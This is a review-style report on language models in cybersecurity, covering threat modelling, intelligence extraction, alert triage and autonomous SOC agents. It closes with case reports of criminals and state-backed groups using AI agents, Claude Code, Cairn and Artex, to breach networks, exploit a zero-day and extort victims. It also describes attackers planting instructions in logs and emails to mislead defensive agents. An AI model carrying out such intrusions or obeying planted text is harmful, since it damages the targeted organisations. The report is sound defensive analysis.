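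A language model could suggest routes to add to the tree. *Towards the generation of hierarchical attack models from cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2024) reports an earlier comparison of ChatGPT's attack trees with published ones, and describes the model as too general-purpose for such a specialised task. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a newer system that builds attack trees and matches them to ATT&CK techniques. A panel of language models rated the system's output, and its developers were still collecting ratings from human experts.

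The clinic then ranks the threats, for example by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. A flood of requests that stops bookings might score 4 × 2 = 8, and theft of the records 2 × 5 = 10. An AI model might score the flood 4 × 5 = 20 and rank it first if its input doesn't include the fact that the clinic can manage for a day without bookings.

Finally, the clinic chooses countermeasures, such as limiting how many records the booking site can request at once. A model can propose these too.

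STRIDE GPT combines several of these steps. According to *Threat Modeling with GenAI and LLM*, a course page from the Swedish university KTH, users describe a system's architecture, software, components and user flows. The tool returns threats sorted by STRIDE category, with suggested countermeasures and guidance on risk scores.

### Scoring a list of threats

Researchers often compare a model's list of threats with one written by experts. Suppose experts list 20 threats to the clinic, a model lists 30, and 12 threats appear on both lists. Recall, the share of the experts' threats that the model found, is 12/20 = 60%. Precision, the share of the model's threats that are on the experts' list, is 12/30 = 40%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.48 here.

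The model's other 18 threats may still be valid. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* that experts miss threats, disagree and work at different levels of detail, and that there is no upper limit on the number of valid threats to a system. If the clinic's experts reviewed the 18 and accepted nine, 21 of the model's 30 threats would be valid, raising its precision to 70%. The experts' list would grow to 29, raising recall to 21/29, or 72%.

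Agreement among experts helps show what counts as a good score. If a second group of experts also listed 20 threats and only 12 matched the first group's, the second group's recall would be 60%, the same as the model's. If 19 matched, the model's 60% would look poor.

The score also depends on what counts as a match. "Someone could steal data" would match almost any threat of disclosure, so a vague threat can score well without being much use. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti say each description should fit the particular system, explain why the threat matters, and identify the design flaw and a remedy.

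### Tests of model-written threat models

*Auspex* (Crossman, 2025) describes a tool whose prompts contain the working knowledge of experienced threat modellers. The tool first turns information about a system's architecture into a description of that system, then runs the description through a series of prompts that identify threats, classify them and suggest countermeasures. This takes minutes, compared with weeks or months by hand, but the experts who rated the output corrected some of its STRIDE labels.

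*ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024), which adapts language models to banking systems, reports precision and recall above 70%. According to Crossman, Microsoft's rule-based threat modelling tool supplied the threats for the paper's 50 example systems, and a language model wrote the countermeasures. These scores may therefore measure agreement with Microsoft's tool more than how many real threats the system finds.

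Adamov and colleagues compared Microsoft's tool with their own, ThreMoLIA, which runs on GPT-5 and retrieves material from catalogues such as ATT&CK. To avoid relying on an expert's or a tool's list, they used two applications that developers had deliberately filled with known vulnerabilities. An expert judged whether at least one threat covered each vulnerability. On a small cloud application, ThreMoLIA covered all seven vulnerabilities and Microsoft's tool covered four. The table gives the results for a practice banking application.

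| Tool and input | Known vulnerabilities covered, of 63 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA with the data flow diagram only | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA with some project documentation as well | 54 |
| ThreMoLIA with further documentation | 52 |
| The last two ThreMoLIA results combined | 58 |

The first batch of documentation helped, but adding the second reduced ThreMoLIA's coverage from 54 vulnerabilities to 52. If the combined total of 58 counts every vulnerability that either version covered, ThreMoLIA gained four with the extra documentation and missed six it had covered before. Running such a tool more than once and combining the lists may be better than giving it everything at once.

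The scoring does not penalise irrelevant threats, so it favours long lists. Adamov and colleagues also tested their own tool. GPT-5's training data may have included the applications, although they changed the names. Microsoft's tool missed all ten vulnerabilities in the banking application's AI customer support, which account for nearly half of its 23-vulnerability gap with the best ThreMoLIA result.

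*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) reported less favourable results. It examined 56 threat models that six tools had generated for two systems with biometric login, and used a program to compare them with lists of threats based on the work of novices and experts. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools did particularly badly on expert-level threats. Better prompts made about as much difference as better models.

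The two results are compatible. Practice applications mostly contain well-known kinds of flaw, which a broad list is likely to cover, whereas experts also think of threats specific to one design. The automatic matching may also have missed some matches that a person would have recognised.

Language models have trouble even sorting threats into STRIDE's categories. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on threats to 5G mobile networks. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were inconsistent and too small to make the models reliable. Some outputs were not valid answers.

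People may not catch a language model's mistakes about threats. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a pilot study in which 41 participants judged whether proposed threats were real, 21 of them with advice from a language model. The groups with the advice accepted more false threats. All 21 people took the model's first answer, and only two had hands-on security experience. Their inexperience could explain some of the errors, but it is also realistic, since tools like STRIDE GPT appeal to teams without an expert. Between 10 and 14 of the 21, depending on the scenario, said the advice was useful.

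### Extracting facts from reports

Threat intelligence analysts read reports of attacks to find out which vulnerabilities the attackers used and what traces they left. These traces, called indicators of compromise, include network addresses and digital fingerprints of malicious files. Analysts also match the attackers' behaviour to ATT&CK techniques and try to identify who was behind the attack, which is called attribution.

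CTIBench, a benchmark from 2024, tests several of these skills. According to *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), its tasks include identifying the type of weakness behind a CVE, predicting a vulnerability's severity, extracting ATT&CK techniques from reports and attributing incidents. The models answered from memory, as *CTIConnect* (2025) notes, whereas an analyst would consult the catalogue. A successor, AthenaBench, draws fresh questions from live databases and adds a task on choosing countermeasures.

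Scores on these benchmarks depend heavily on how researchers run them. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight security benchmarks and found that a single choice in the set-up could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. In one case, the software cut off a model's output at the first line break, before the model had given an answer. CTIBench and AthenaBench also ranked the same models quite differently on two pairs of similar tasks, largely because only one benchmark gave partial credit and the two treated alternative names for the same group differently.

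The questions in these benchmarks are also much shorter than the texts an analyst reads. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) cites earlier studies that reported precision of 83% to 89% on passages of about 20 to 100 words. The paper used 350 full reports averaging 3,009 words. The table shows how GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 performed without examples or extra training.

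| Fact to extract | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign (the group and its start date) | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Vulnerabilities used | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| Methods of attack | 53–68% | 74–83% |

A full report often mentions other groups and earlier attacks, and the models included these in their answers. Showing the models a few solved examples raised their precision on vulnerabilities by six or seven percentage points but lowered it on groups by three to seven. After extra training on such reports, Gemini's precision on attack methods rose from 68% to 89%, while GPT-4o's precision on groups fell from 87% to 68%.

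Mezzi and colleagues call the models inconsistent, but their evidence is weaker here. When they repeated each extraction ten times, the overall scores varied by at most two percentage points. Two runs could still name different vulnerabilities and get the same score, which would matter to someone deciding what to patch. The variation reached six points when the models answered questions about attackers from memory. The researchers used an identical prompt each time. In ordinary use the wording also changes, and the threat modelling blog Shostack + Friends warns that changes that mean nothing to a person can dramatically alter a model's answers.

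*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) found the same problem in models newer than the 2024 ones, using the same collection of reports. GPT-6.1-Sol found 90% of the vulnerabilities in the reference answers, but only 6% of the vulnerabilities it listed were in those answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much cheaper model, did about equally well. The 6% isn't comparable with the earlier figure of about 70%, because Qian checked every vulnerability a model mentioned against a list of only the main ones.

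Qian also examined the types of error. In a weighted sample of extracted items, 65.6% were real names or numbers from the report's background material, 19.9% were relevant to the attack but missing from the reference answers, and 10% were correct. Only 1.2% had no support in the text. These shares suggest that most errors come from confusing what a report mentions with what the attackers used, but two language models did the labelling, so people still need to check it. Stricter instructions would fix some of the errors. Asking for only the main entity improved the F1 score for groups by 0.11 to 0.17 but didn't help with vulnerabilities.

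### ATT&CK mapping and attribution

Mapping behaviour to ATT&CK is harder than copying a name from a report, because the report may describe a technique without naming it. For example, an analyst has to recognise a malicious hyperlink in an email attachment as "Spearphishing Link". *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) tested open-weight models on complex reports with 114 possible techniques, and the best F1 score was 0.22. Human annotators reached an agreement score of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect. The task is therefore difficult for people too, but their disagreements can't explain a score as low as 0.22.

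*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results with material from the daily work of threat analysts at Microsoft. GPT-4o identified ATT&CK techniques with 28% precision and 23% recall, an F1 score of about 0.25. It once paired the number of one technique with the name of another. In another error, a model reported a code that identified a software change as the fingerprint of a malicious file. As with most of the errors in Qian's sample, the code was real but meant something else.

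The models did better at selecting articles for analysts to read. The published rates imply that 99 of the 488 articles were relevant and that GPT-4o accepted about 273, including 98 of the relevant ones. Its precision was only 36%, but analysts could have skipped about 215 articles and missed only one relevant article.

Attribution is uncertain even for people, because different groups use similar methods and some imitate others. *AURA* (2025) therefore scores a system on its top two suspects as well as its first choice, and separates the group from the country it may work for. When Mezzi and colleagues gave models a group's name and description, the models named its country correctly in 70% to 78% of cases. Two models got the type of attacker, such as criminal or state-backed, right only 2% of the time. Guessing should score higher, so these models probably used the labels differently from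 the reference answers.

Chen and colleagues also found that models were better at explaining how an attack happened than at describing who did it. GPT-4o's descriptions of attackers scored 1.5 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.7 for its accounts of the cause. The scores came from a language model that had agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time in earlier tests.

### Confidence scores

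An analyst could check fewer results if a model's confidence showed which ones were right. Researchers measure this with the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in group i and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. Mezzi and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it gave to its own words, and found a calibration error of 0.28 for vulnerabilities. Qian asked newer models to state their confidence and found errors of 0.53 to 0.94. This overconfidence remained when Qian rescored a sample of answers with labels that showed which ones were relevant to the attack, so the strict scoring doesn't explain it.

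Repeating an extraction can help identify which answers are correct. Qian ran each extraction five times and ranked the answers by how often they appeared. In a simulation, an analyst who checked only the top 20% of the ranked vulnerabilities would have found 96% of the correct ones. The ranking worked badly for attacking groups, where 11 of the first 13 answers were wrong.

A highly ranked answer can still be false. Qian added one false sentence to each of 45 test cases, linking an invented vulnerability to the attack, and the two cheaper models accepted the link in at least 95.6% of cases, with high confidence. An analyst with no other source might believe it too. In another test, one model made a mistake that a careful reader wouldn't, linking the vulnerability to the attack in 26.7% of cases even though the added sentence said they were unrelated.

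### Retrieval, structure and review

Retrieval helps most with facts that can be checked against a database. Microsoft's analysts use a system that searches for further sources, checks technical details against outside databases and takes corrections from experts. Chen and colleagues report that the system raised precision by two to five percentage points for indicators and by one to seven for ATT&CK techniques, while recall for techniques fell by up to two points. Checking the ATT&CK catalogue can correct a technique's name but can't confirm that the attackers used it. In Qian's tests, retrieval and step-by-step reasoning raised the F1 score for groups by up to 0.13 but made almost no difference for vulnerabilities.

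Retrieval can also supply the business context that generic threat lists lack. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites a system that combines an organisation's own records with public vulnerability data and writes reports with 93% accuracy. The figure comes from another team, and "accuracy" could mean only that the reports' statements were correct, not that they covered what mattered most.

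Some evidence supports giving models a fixed procedure. In *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), three security analysts accepted or rejected models' work on attribution, attackers' behaviour, priorities and responses. They accepted more of it, especially from the stronger models, when the models followed a standard sequence of steps, but complex cases still needed human oversight.

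AI can also catch what human reviewers miss. One of Microsoft's experts praised the system for finding that many devices had shipped with a blank administrator password, which the expert had missed after reading several articles. But reviewers need enough knowledge to reject a plausible but wrong answer, and most participants in the threat-validation pilot probably lacked that knowledge.

Most of these studies start from reports that an analyst has already written. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) instead tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 on raw evidence from 49 malware samples and five replayed attacks. The models separated malicious indicators from harmless activity better than fixed rules did, and recognised techniques that the rules missed. However, the models found only a fraction of the indicators and had difficulty tying every claim to the evidence.

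Vasan and colleagues also surveyed 18 people who produce threat intelligence at five organisations. Only three used language models, and 17 named the risk of exposing sensitive information when sharing findings. When their instructions put privacy first, the models removed nearly every name and identifying detail. But they couldn't pick out the details other organisations would need to recognise the same attack, so an analyst had to decide what to leave in.

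## Detecting and triaging attacks

Threat intelligence mostly describes attacks that somebody has already investigated. Defenders also have to notice new attacks in logs where nearly every entry is harmless, and decide what to do before the damage spreads.

### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

Security teams used machine learning to search their logs long before language models existed. One kind, the classifier, needs labelled examples of attacks, preferably from the network it will guard, but a clinic that has never recorded a break-in has no examples of its own. A classifier can also miss an attack that is unlike anything in its training data.

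The other kind, the anomaly detector, learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alert when something differs from it. It needs no examples of attacks, so it can flag a method nobody has seen before. But a thief who used a receptionist's password to open 20 patient files a day, during working hours, might never stand out. The detector also flags harmless changes, such as a software update or a new employee's habits. If an intruder was already in the network when the clinic collected the training data, the detector may learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal.

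Some newer systems group related events or trace which program started which, so that several minor oddities together can raise an alert. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that these systems still follow a fixed procedure and can't decide what else to look up when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Why most alerts are false

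Suppose a network records 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless events | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alerts are real, or about 9%. If b is the share of events that are malicious (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

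share of alerts that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

People who overlook how rare attacks are expect a much higher share of alerts to be real, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that because attacks are rare, the false-positive rate limits how useful a detector can be. If the detector above caught every attack, the share of real alerts would barely change, but that share would rise to about 50% if the detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless events instead of 0.1%.

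Axelsson's own example was harsher. It assumed a million log records a day, one or two intrusions, ten records per intrusion and a single security officer, according to lecture slides from UBC (2012). With two intrusions a day, the detector above would be right about 2% of the time. UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, another set of lecture slides, warns that people ignore or switch off a system that raises too many false alarms.

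More evidence can make a weak alert convincing. In the example, an alert raises the probability of an attack from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11. A second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise it to about 99%. But real evidence is seldom independent. If the first alert fired because a receptionist was working late, another check that also looks at the time of day adds nothing. Analysts spend much of their time looking for evidence that does add something, and language models might take over this work.

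### What language models add

Larger organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors their systems. Its junior analysts triage each alert, closing it or passing it to someone more senior. Suppose a computer at the clinic triggers an alert by contacting an unfamiliar internet address. An analyst has to find out whether the address has a bad reputation, which computer contacted it and who uses that computer. This may take four programs, each with its own way of searching.

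A language model can summarise the alert in plain words and write the search queries. If it can also run them, it can gather the context, using each result to choose the next search, which the older systems could not do. Finally, it can propose a verdict, such as harmless, malicious or uncertain.

In all these uses, the model only advises, and a person can reject its conclusion. A model acts autonomously if it can close an alert that no one has read, disable an account or disconnect a machine. Companies increasingly market autonomous products for SOCs, but Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* that there is little research on how people use them. Most of the evidence from working analysts is about models that only advise.

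### Microsoft's randomised trials

Microsoft employees have run several randomised trials of their company's products. The first, *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), tested an assistant now called Security Copilot on 149 novices and 147 security professionals. Participants investigated two simulated attacks, and half of each group had the assistant. They answered questions and wrote a summary, which a language model checked for 15 key facts.

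| Average score | Novices without Copilot | Novices with Copilot | Professionals without Copilot | Professionals with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, out of 15 | 7.15 | 9.67 | 9.07 | 9.74 |
| Key facts in the summary, out of 15 | 5.89 | 10.61 | 4.67 | 6.95 |

Copilot raised novices' scores on the questions by 35% and professionals' by 7%. Less experienced people also seemed to gain more in the hacking trials. After adjusting for accuracy, the researchers estimated that Copilot saved both groups about a quarter of their time. But professionals were 26% slower with it on one short task, perhaps because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

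The summary scores are harder to interpret. Novices included more key facts than professionals whether both groups had Copilot or neither did, which suggests that the count is a poor measure of expertise. Participants could also paste in Copilot's summary, and the grader did not look for unsupported claims, so invented details did not lower the score. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks closely matched what Copilot was built to do and that real work would match it less well.

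*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) found similar gains among 181 people doing IT administration. Those with Copilot were about 35% more accurate and took 30% less time. A quarter of the comparison group had used some other AI tool, mostly ChatGPT, so the trial measured what Copilot added to the tools people already had.

The most informative trial for triage is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Phishing emails try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Large companies receive hundreds or thousands of reports of suspicious emails a week. Microsoft's agent sorts these reports and closes the ones it judges harmless without anyone reading them.

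The trial randomly assigned 167 analysts to three groups. The first worked without the agent. The second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged as malicious listed first. The third saw the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent had sorted them. Each analyst judged 25 emails. For two of these, one malicious and one harmless, the researcher planted wrong agent verdicts because the agent had made no errors on the 93 emails in the collection.

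Bono estimates that analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if they skipped everything it had cleared. This figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes. In Microsoft's larger internal samples, its precision and recall were each about 80%, which lowers the estimate to about five times as many. Roughly four-fifths of the gain comes from skipping emails rather than from the agent's explanations.

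Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts checked the emails it flagged as malicious about as carefully as the group without the agent did, but they trusted it too much when it cleared an email. They missed 46% of the malicious emails it had cleared, compared with 17% in the other group. Bono concludes that showing analysts the cleared emails has little benefit, since they would mostly accept the agent's verdicts.

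The trial's own figures suggest a larger benefit. If the agent flags 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, they catch about 70%. If analysts also read the emails the agent cleared and caught 54% of the malicious ones, the total would rise to about 81%. Whether the extra 11 percentage points are worth the time depends on how much harm a missed email could do. The group without the agent caught 79%. The difference from 70% was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily have failed to detect a real loss.

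### Analysts at work

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines how security analysts use a model when nobody sets them a task. Researchers from Australia's national science agency and the security company eSentire analysed 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months in 2023 and 2024. The analysts most often asked the model to explain a computer command (31% of queries) or help with writing (22%). One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 used the model relatively little.

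Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves. But the analysts had little choice, because the model had no access to the company's monitoring systems and they could not give it confidential data, so it could rarely have judged an alert properly. The queries also don't show whether the model's answers were right or improved anyone's investigation.

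Researchers at the University of South Florida and Cyber Florida tested a more capable assistant in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's SOC and built an agent that searched its systems and drafted reports. The agent could read data but not change anything, and it ran on local open-weight models so that private data stayed inside the university. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the work.

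Over about three months, six experienced analysts used the agent on 108 alerts of their choice. In their final reports, they kept at least some of the agent's text in 91% of cases, its verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%. Of the 40 alerts the agent labeled uncertain, the analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same kind of network connection. Such connections are suspicious in general but ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices, and the agent had no way to look this up.

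Analysts processed only three alerts with the agent in the first four weeks because they couldn't tell whether it had really found what it reported. The researchers then added screenshots of each source the agent had consulted, and within about two months analysts were using it for nearly half of all alerts. Other changes and growing familiarity probably helped too. The screenshots did not expose every error. In one case the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared nowhere in the evidence, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it came from.

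Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time, but they relied on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took before. Such estimates can be far off. In Microsoft's first trial, novices thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes, but those without it took only five minutes longer, partly because many of them gave up. The university study also can't show how accurate the agent was, because nobody independently checked the alerts and the analysts read the agent's conclusions before reaching their own.

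### Agents that investigate alone

Laboratory tests can check an agent's conclusions against a known answer. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), a study from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, gave 11 models the evidence from 25 training incidents and asked a series of questions about each. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered an average of 82% of the questions correctly, but got every question right in only eight incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and got every question right in five.

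The incidents had about nine questions each. If every answer had an independent 82% chance of being right, a model would complete about four of the 25 incidents. Claude did better because its mistakes clustered. For instance, an agent that fails to extract a malicious file will get every later question about that file wrong. Real incidents don't come with a list of questions, so an agent also has to work out what to ask.

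An agent can also reach the right verdict without investigating. *SIR-Bench* (2026) calls this "alert parroting", which means restating the alert without finding anything new. The benchmark has 794 cases, and its scoring assumes that nothing happened unless the agent provides evidence beyond the alert.

Tsegai and colleagues, from Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University, tested whether agents could decide what to look up. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave agents 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. All five agent designs used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The best design dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2%.

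Many of the errors began with an empty search result. One design dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own work also led to more errors. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones.

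The researchers then built AIDA, in which one agent investigates an alert, a second challenges its conclusion and a third decides. The third agent can request more evidence, and it requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it to analysts. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent analysts about 12 harmless ones. It did nearly as well with a small open-weight model, which suggests that the design mattered more than the model.

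AIDA may not do so well elsewhere, for two reasons. Its developers designed it after studying failures on the same 1,247 alerts used to test it. The alerts were also unusually easy to separate. Two types of alert about web-server errors accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A simple rule that passed on only those two types would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false positives, which is more attacks and fewer false positives than AIDA managed. Nearly all of the attack alerts came from noisy scans for weaknesses, so the test is weak evidence of how well AIDA detects quieter intrusions.

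The base rate matters here too. In the test, 18% of alerts came from an attack. If only one in 1,000 did, and AIDA kept the same error rates, about 8% of the alerts it passed on would be real. Analysts would still have far fewer alerts to read, but a system that disconnected a machine for every alert AIDA passed on would be wrong about 12 times out of 13.

### When a system should act by itself

A missed intrusion can give an attacker weeks to copy records or prepare to encrypt them. *PocketAgents*, a 2026 paper on defensive agents, cites the breach of the American credit agency Equifax as an example of the harm a slow response can cause. But if a system wrongly isolates a hospital's records server, doctors lose access to allergy records just as they would in a real attack. An attacking agent can often continue after a failed step, while every false alarm by a defending agent may disrupt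 the organisation. This is one reason some people consider defence harder to automate.

Suppose p is the probability that an alert is real, L is the loss that isolating a machine would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of isolating the machine by mistake. Isolation is worthwhile on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + L)

The table applies this to the clinic, with invented costs.

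| Machine | Cost of a mistake (C) | Loss prevented (L) | Isolate if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist's laptop | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Records server at night | 5 | 200 | 2% |
| Records server during surgery hours | 100 | 200 | 33% |

An alert with a 9% chance of being real would justify isolating the laptop at any time, but the server only at night. Automatic action is also most useful at night, when the contractor is asleep. However, the formula treats each alert separately. With 1,000 false alerts, the laptop would be offline so often that the staff would demand an end to automatic isolation. Even actions that cause little disruption therefore need a low false-positive rate.

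The probability itself may be wrong, and a language model's stated confidence is a poor guide to it, as Qian found with threat reports. Models also differ in how readily they act. In *OpenSec* (2026), a test of agents that respond to simulated incidents, GPT-5.2 acted at the fourth step, before the attacker began moving between machines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70% of the incident before acting. Acting early can stop an attack sooner, but it leaves less time to check whether an attack is happening.

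*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes using language models only for queries, summaries and reports, while a separately trained program chooses from a short list of ways to contain an attack. It also recommends deciding in advance which actions are reversible and which need human approval. At the clinic, the system might block an internet address or isolate a laptop by itself, but need the manager's approval to disconnect the server during surgery hours.

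Writing incident-response rules into a model's instructions may not be enough to make it follow them. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) compared response plans from two companies' models with analysts' plans for 200 real incidents at a financial-sector SOC. A model's plan can contain only permitted actions and still skip a mandatory step or a required approval. When both models were given the same written policy, one became more compliant and the other less. It is therefore safer to enforce the rules with ordinary software that checks each plan before it is carried out. Human approval is a weaker safeguard if the system only forwards alerts it classifies as real, because nobody then sees the attacks it dismissed.

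### Attempts to mislead the model

Attackers write some of what a defensive model reads, including emails, file names and parts of the logs. They can try to make an attack look routine, or include text that the model might treat as an instruction. Older anomaly detectors have a similar weakness if they keep learning from current activity, because an intruder who changes behaviour gradually may shift the baseline they use for normal activity.

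An attacker may want the model to dismiss a real attack or to react to a false one. *OpenSec* tests the latter, using evidence designed to make an agent contain something harmless. If the clinic's agent could disconnect the records server without approval, an attacker who fooled it could shut the clinic down without breaking into the server.

No known method reliably stops a language model from following planted instructions, so limits on what it can do matter more than warnings in its prompt. The university's agent could only read data, so if it were misled, it could waste time or produce a wrong report but could not change any system. The analyst could still believe the wrong report, which is another reason to show the original evidence next to the model's account.

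## Case reports of misuse and of tests that exceeded their authorisation

Attackers use agents similar to those that testers and defenders use, and sometimes the same software. Most of the public evidence of this comes from case reports by AI developers, security companies and government agencies. Other reports describe agents that exceeded the authorised scope of legitimate tests.

### Anthropic's disclosures in 2025

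Anthropic published two of the earliest detailed cases, both involving its coding agent, Claude Code. In August 2025, it reported a campaign of theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services. A criminal used the agent to look for ways into networks, collect passwords, help decide which data to take and draft ransom notes, and threatened to publish the stolen data. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Because the figure of 17 counts known targets rather than attempts, it cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

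In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The operators picked about 30 targets and approved the main steps. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, AI agents mapped the targets' systems, exploited vulnerabilities, moved between machines and analysed what they found. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its findings, as a penetration tester would.

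Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work in that campaign. The estimate depends on what counts as work, because choosing 30 targets takes very few actions, but the rest of the campaign followed from that choice. Anthropic later gave the campaign the maximum score of 100 on its own risk scale, and expects the scaffolds attackers build to become a better sign of danger than the techniques they ask a model for.

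### Cairn and the universities

On 10 September 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team found an attacker's server that anyone on the internet could access without logging in. The server ran Cairn, an open-source scaffold that coordinates several agents, and held the full history of a campaign against universities in East Asia. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that the operator wrote in Simplified Chinese and used China's time zone. Amazon linked the operator to China with moderate confidence, based on these clues and the choice of targets.

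*Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a campaign of about 48 hours in which the operator gave AI agents a list of addresses and the goal of gaining control of a machine, and the agents chose the steps. Most of the campaign failed. The agents spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database without getting in. They also collected about 80 real usernames from public pages and spent six hours trying more than 30,000 combinations of names and passwords, but none worked.

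They then reached a server running an open-source program for labelling medical images, and found an unreported vulnerability in the program. The 11 minutes in the headline run from the agents' first survey of the program until they could write files on the server. They took full control in a later session.

Zorz (2026) reports in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* that the operator stepped in once. In that session, they gave the agents a route into a second university that used the same program and told them to attack other machines there. Amazon believes the attacker had opened the route with the same zero-day.

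Amazon contacted the program's maintainers, who fixed the vulnerability. It also worked with a government partner to notify the universities. On 23 November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies three days to install the fix.

This case is more informative than most because the server's history included the failures. The two failed efforts took about 22 hours, about 120 times as long as the 11-minute effort that succeeded. A human intruder might have given up during those hours, but continuing required very little of the operator. Finding an unknown vulnerability in an unfamiliar program during a live attack is stronger evidence of what the agents added than password guessing, an old technique that needs no language model.

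Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to document attacks that used Cairn. Google saw it in intrusions at American aerospace companies, and Gambit Security found criminals using it against online retailers. Cairn's developer describes it as a general-purpose problem solver. Eyal Sela of Gambit told Greig that this makes it less predictable than Artex, because Cairn has no built-in structure for security work.

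### Artex

Artex is an open-source penetration-testing platform that a Chinese security engineer released in the summer of 2026. A user states a goal in ordinary language and connects a language model, and agents then do the work, from reconnaissance to copying data out. On 13 November, the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it. Some intrusions took under three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*.

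The FBI's summary, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes two campaigns. In one, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, they compromised a backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The second figure counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many customers' systems they got into.

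Amazon gathered its evidence on Artex with decoys, servers that exist only to attract attackers. Between 3 October and 5 November, the decoys captured requests from Artex agents that contained the agents' working memory, according to Moses, security chief of the Amazon unit that published the findings. One operation stole credentials for AI services and used them to pay for the models that searched for more credentials. Another used live deepfakes against identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

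The published accounts contain little about what failed. Artex makes so many attempts that it sets off alarms, but the FBI says it works too fast for many defenders to keep up. In the instances the FBI analysed, attackers most often ran Artex on cheap Chinese models with few apparent safeguards.

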